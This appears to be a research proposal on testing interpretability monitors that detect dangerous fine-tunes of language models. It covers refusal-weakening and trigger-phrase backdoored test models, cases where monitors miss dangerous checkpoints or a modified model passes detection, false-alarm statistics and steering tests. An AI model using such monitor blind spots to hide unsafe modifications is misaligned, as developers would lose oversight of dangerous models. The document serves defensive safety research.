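In a follow-up experiment, the researchers controlled for the subject of the data by training some models on reckless advice about extreme sports and others on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, the sensible advice caused 72% as much movement as the reckless advice, so the amount of movement was a poor guide to danger. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of safe ones.

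Changing the set-up in other ways caused more trouble:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights instead of an adapter | about 22% |
| New model (Qwen 2.5 14B), monitor reused unchanged | 100% |
| Same new model, monitor refitted to it | 16.4% |
| No harmful advice of any kind in the fitting data | 68.0% |

In the last case, the fitting data still included insecure code and jailbreak examples, but in most models these produced few dangerous checkpoints for the monitor to learn from. A monitor for weapons advice would probably have the same problem, because real examples of dangerous fine-tunes are scarce.

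Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a simpler measure on 14 public models, some of which other people had modified to refuse less. The measure is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along a difference-of-means direction:

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless prompts, and σ is their typical spread. Averages of 9 and 3 with a spread of 1.5 give a separation of 4, above the 3.5 that Messenger requires for a pass.

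Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models, classified the fourteenth, and repeated this for every model. The method was right on 10 of the 14. With so few models, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 42% to 92%. Separation correlated at −0.546 with how often the models complied with 20 harmful requests, accounting for about 30% of the variation.

One fine-tune of Llama 3.1 passed comfortably, with a separation of 5.45, yet complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Messenger concludes that activation measurements of this kind can't detect such models, but a measure of the refusal signal might have detected this one. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can go on representing requests as harmful after it stops refusing them.

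### Building the fine-tuned models

No one has built the following collection of models, although parts of it have precedents.

| Group | Training data | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, general | Customer service, maths, translation | Measures ordinary false alarms |
| Harmless science | Coursework in biology or chemistry | Exposes monitors that react to the subject |
| Weaker refusals | Examples of obedience without weapons content | Raises willingness |
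| Added capability | A safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge | Raises capability |
| Mixed | Obedience, stand-in knowledge and ordinary data | Resembles the most serious case |
| Triggered | Obedience only after a set phrase | Tests for hidden changes |

The harmless science group matters most for a weapons monitor, and it has hardly any precedent. Only one of Egler and colleagues' five harmless models was of this kind, fine-tuned on proteins involved in disease, and *AuditBench* had no harmless models.

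Each dangerous dataset should have a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and similar answer lengths, as in the sports experiment. Otherwise a monitor could succeed by detecting the subject or the length of the answers. If a model is trained to behave dangerously when it sees a trigger phrase, its counterpart could be trained to answer in French when it sees one. A monitor that flags both models is detecting triggers whether or not they lead to dangerous behavior.

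The stand-in could be an invented technical field with its own facts and procedures. Researchers would then know that the original model had never learned it, and they would not have to train a model on hazardous material. However, a feature that tracks learning about an invented field might not track learning about pathogens.

Researchers should classify each model by what it does after training, not by the name of its dataset. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on number sequences from a dataset designed to cause misalignment, but the sequences caused almost none. A chemistry dataset that looks harmless could still weaken a model's refusals.

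### Measuring willingness and capability

To measure willingness, researchers could give the original and fine-tuned models the same weapons-related requests, with separate sets for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could stop each answer after a sentence or two, which would show most refusals without producing much dangerous text.

To keep refusals from distorting the measurement of capability, the researchers could give copies of the original and fine-tuned models the same brief training to remove refusals, then test both on questions and troubleshooting tasks from the stand-in field. They could measure real weapons knowledge with WMDP and a small set of tasks in a secure facility. Qualified experts would grade the answers there without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers would publish only the scores. If the experts ranked the models very differently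 from the stand-in tests, the stand-in results would be weak evidence of weapons capability.

A single risk score would hide whether fine-tuning made a model more willing to help with harmful requests or better at helping. Suppose the original model tries to help with 2% of these requests, and experts rate its help at 30 out of 100. One fine-tuned version tries to help with 60% of them, and its help is still rated 30. Another still tries to help with only 2%, but its help is rated 60. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.6 for the original, 18 for the first version and 1.2 for the second. The second version scores far lower than the first, even though anyone who removed its refusals would get much better help from it.

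Researchers should report models near the boundary between safe and dangerous separately. All six dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed in the sports experiment had misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%. If a model's true rate is 6%, an estimate from 200 answers has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so some of these misses may come from noise in the behavioural test. Researchers could count models above 10% as dangerous, those below 2% as safe, and those in between as borderline.

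### Keeping the test models hidden

The best precedent for the procedure is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that the organisers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They split most of the collections of models into a public training set, a test set and a holdout set. Competing teams submitted detectors as software, which the organisers ran on machines without internet access. The organisers also limited how often each team could submit, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error.

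False positives were "a major issue" throughout the TrojAI programme, partly because detectors confused backdoors with ordinary classification errors. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Only 194 of the models were large language models, so TrojAI is a better guide to how to run such a test than to how well detectors would perform in it.

In the proposed experiment, researchers would use some of the models to choose the features, thresholds and layers, then fix these choices before the hidden test. That test would use new kinds of training data and at least one new model family. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) similarly proposes that interpretability claims in general should hold up on data unlike the original data, and that researchers should publish results in a form that lets others recompute the scores.

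Setting the thresholds before testing also prevents researchers from interpreting the results generously afterwards. Messenger reports that comparing a model's directions with those of a clean original catches a modified Gemma model that passes the separation test. But the cosine similarity was 0.84, above the paper's required 0.8, so the model would pass that comparison too.

### Chance findings among thousands of features

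In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) produces the same kind of result with a language model whose weights are random. The model has learned nothing, but some of its activations appear to track whether a film review is positive.

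Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, and researchers keep every feature whose change differs between dangerous and harmless fine-tunes with p below 0.001. Chance alone produces a difference that large once in 1,000 tests. Even if no feature had anything to do with danger, they would expect

65,536 × 0.001 ≈ 66

chance hits. If 200 features pass, about a third of them could be false. A language model could still write a sinister description for some of the 66.

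Small collections of models make this worse. There are 252 ways to pick five models out of ten, so if 65,536 features varied at random, about 260 of them (65,536 / 252) would score higher in all five dangerous models than in any of the five harmless ones. Perfect separation is therefore weak evidence with so few models. The expected number of features that separate the groups by chance falls to 0.35 with ten models of each kind and to 0.02 with twelve.

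The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000008 here. Confirming the shortlist on new models is easier. If the 66 chance hits had to pass the 0.001 threshold again on a second set of fine-tunes, the expected number to pass would be less than 0.1. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop methods for screening thousands of neurons at once.

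These calculations cover only the choice of features. Researchers also choose layers, prompts and ways of averaging, and each choice makes it more likely that a monitor will look good by chance. To account for all of these choices, researchers can shuffle the labels "dangerous" and "harmless" among the development models, rerun the whole procedure, and repeat this many times. If shuffled labels often produce a monitor that looks as good as the real one, the real one's performance is probably due to chance.

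*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a model with randomised weights. That check is useful for a new dictionary, but comparison with a harmless fine-tune is a harder test for a monitor, because any training changes the activations and fine-tuning often makes existing features fire in new contexts.

### How many models the test needs

If a monitor catches all 30 dangerous models in a test, its true miss rate could still be close to 10%. A monitor that misses a share m of dangerous models catches n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

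m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, m is 9.5%. The same formula applies to false alarms.

| To show, with no errors in the test | Models needed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 dangerous |
| False alarm rate below 1% | 299 harmless |
| False alarm rate below 0.5% | 598 harmless |

A good monitor could easily fail a test that allows no false alarms. If its actual false alarm rate were 0.1%, it would have a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm among 598 harmless models. A fairer test would use about 2,000 harmless models and allow up to four false alarms. Passing it would still support a rate below 0.5%. A company that hosts customers' fine-tuned models could include some of them in the test, with permission, after checking that they were harmless.

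Each of the four dangerous groups would need about 60 models, because a monitor could detect weakened refusals well but miss every gain in capability, and pooling the groups would hide that failure.

The models also have to be reasonably independent. Three training runs on the same data with different random seeds give less information than runs on three different datasets. If results within each set of three have a correlation of 0.5, 30 runs give only about as much information as 15 independent ones, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 18%. Nghiem and colleagues sensibly calculated their margins of error from the 36 runs instead of treating the 468 checkpoints as independent.

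### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose 10 of 1,000 fine-tunes are dangerous and a monitor detects 90% of them. It catches nine. If it also flags 5% of the 990 harmless models, that adds about 50 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, there are about five false alarms, and the share of flags that are correct rises to 9 / (9 + 4.95) ≈ 65%. Perfect detection with a false alarm rate of 5% would bring that share to only 17%, so in this range cutting false alarms helps far more than improving detection.

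Experiments usually contain a much higher proportion of dangerous models than a real service would. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, 213 of the 218 alarms (98%) were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of cases were dangerous, only about a third of alarms would be correct.

Researchers should report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 0.5%, as well as the AUROC. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms for any developer to use. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent had an AUROC of 0.849 when it could see only the training data and 0.811 when it had all its tools. But at a 1% false alarm rate, its detection rate was more than twice as high with all its tools as with the training data alone.

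### What features add to other checks

The hidden test should run several methods on the same models at the same false alarm rate:

- learned features from a fixed dictionary
- probes and trait directions
- differences in output probabilities, including Diff Mining
- behavioural tests on the original and fine-tuned models
- screening of the training data
- the size of the activation change, as a minimum standard

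The comparison should also include Parekh's CANARY, because its published error rates come from very small models. It should report how much compute each method used, so that a monitor doesn't score better merely because the other methods were run on fewer prompts.

The value of adding a feature monitor depends on how many dangerous models it catches that behavioural tests miss, which its overall detection rate doesn't measure. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 dangerous models and a feature monitor catches 70. If the tests already caught 68 of those 70, the monitor adds two. If they caught only 55 of them, it adds 15, bringing the total to 95.

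Using both methods can also double the false alarm rate. If each has a rate of 0.5%, the combination could reach 1%. A fair comparison is with behavioural tests alone, using a threshold that also allows 1% false alarms and enough extra prompts to match the compute needed to run the monitor.

### How early the signal appears

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a more basic problem. The internal changes rose and fell throughout training, regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

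An alarm that gives no advance warning could still be useful if it goes off as soon as misalignment begins. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps and found that models had, on average, learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. A developer alerted at that point could return to the previous checkpoint and lose little of the intended training.

The proposed experiment should save checkpoints about as often and record when each method first raises an alarm. The behavioural test needs enough prompts at each checkpoint, or the monitor will seem early only because that test is insensitive. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. With 13 independent checks, each with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, a harmless run would have a 6.3% chance of at least one false alarm, so researchers should set the alarm threshold to limit the false-alarm rate over the whole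 run.

### Testing cause by steering

After the predictions are complete, the researchers could steer the dangerous models to see whether the tracked features affect the advice. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how necessary a component is for a behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (score without the component) / (original score)

Suppose a fine-tuned model tries to help with 40% of weapons requests, and removing a compliance feature reduces this to 10%. The feature's necessity is the proportional reduction, 0.75. If removing random features of similar size reduces the rate only to 36%, a necessity of 0.1, the compliance feature has a real effect. Fine-tuning would usually weaken a refusal feature, so researchers would restore it instead of removing it.

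They should also try the reverse, adding the same change to the original model to see whether it becomes more willing. The effect should also be specific, which Barez and colleagues measure by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on all behaviours tested. If steering changes weapons help by 30 percentage points, answers to harmless science questions by 6 and general fluency by 4, the specificity is 30/40 = 0.75. A low value would suggest that steering had simply damaged the model.

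A feature that fails these tests could still work as an alarm. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from saying that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. An alarm depends on claims near the bottom of that scale. Anthropic hoped in 2024 that controlling certain features could give "high assurance" against dangerous advice, which would depend on claims near the top.

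### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The researchers should write down their criteria before opening the hidden test. Reasonable ones would be that, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, feature tracking

- detects at least 80% of the models in each dangerous group, including those from a new model family
- detects clearly more than the best probe or output comparison
- catches at least a quarter of the dangerous models that behavioural tests missed

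The exact numbers are debatable, but settling them beforehand prevents researchers from adjusting them to fit the results. A method that met only the first criterion would work, but a developer would have no reason to choose it over a probe. A method that met only the third could still be worth running as a second check.

A second team should then repeat the work with its own dictionary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three, and SAEs fail on reproducibility. If two dictionaries trained from different starting points flagged different models, the developer couldn't rely on either.

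Training can weaken a monitor's signal, so a developer would need to repeat the test after any major change to the model or its training method, using new harmless and dangerous fine-tunes and setting the threshold again.
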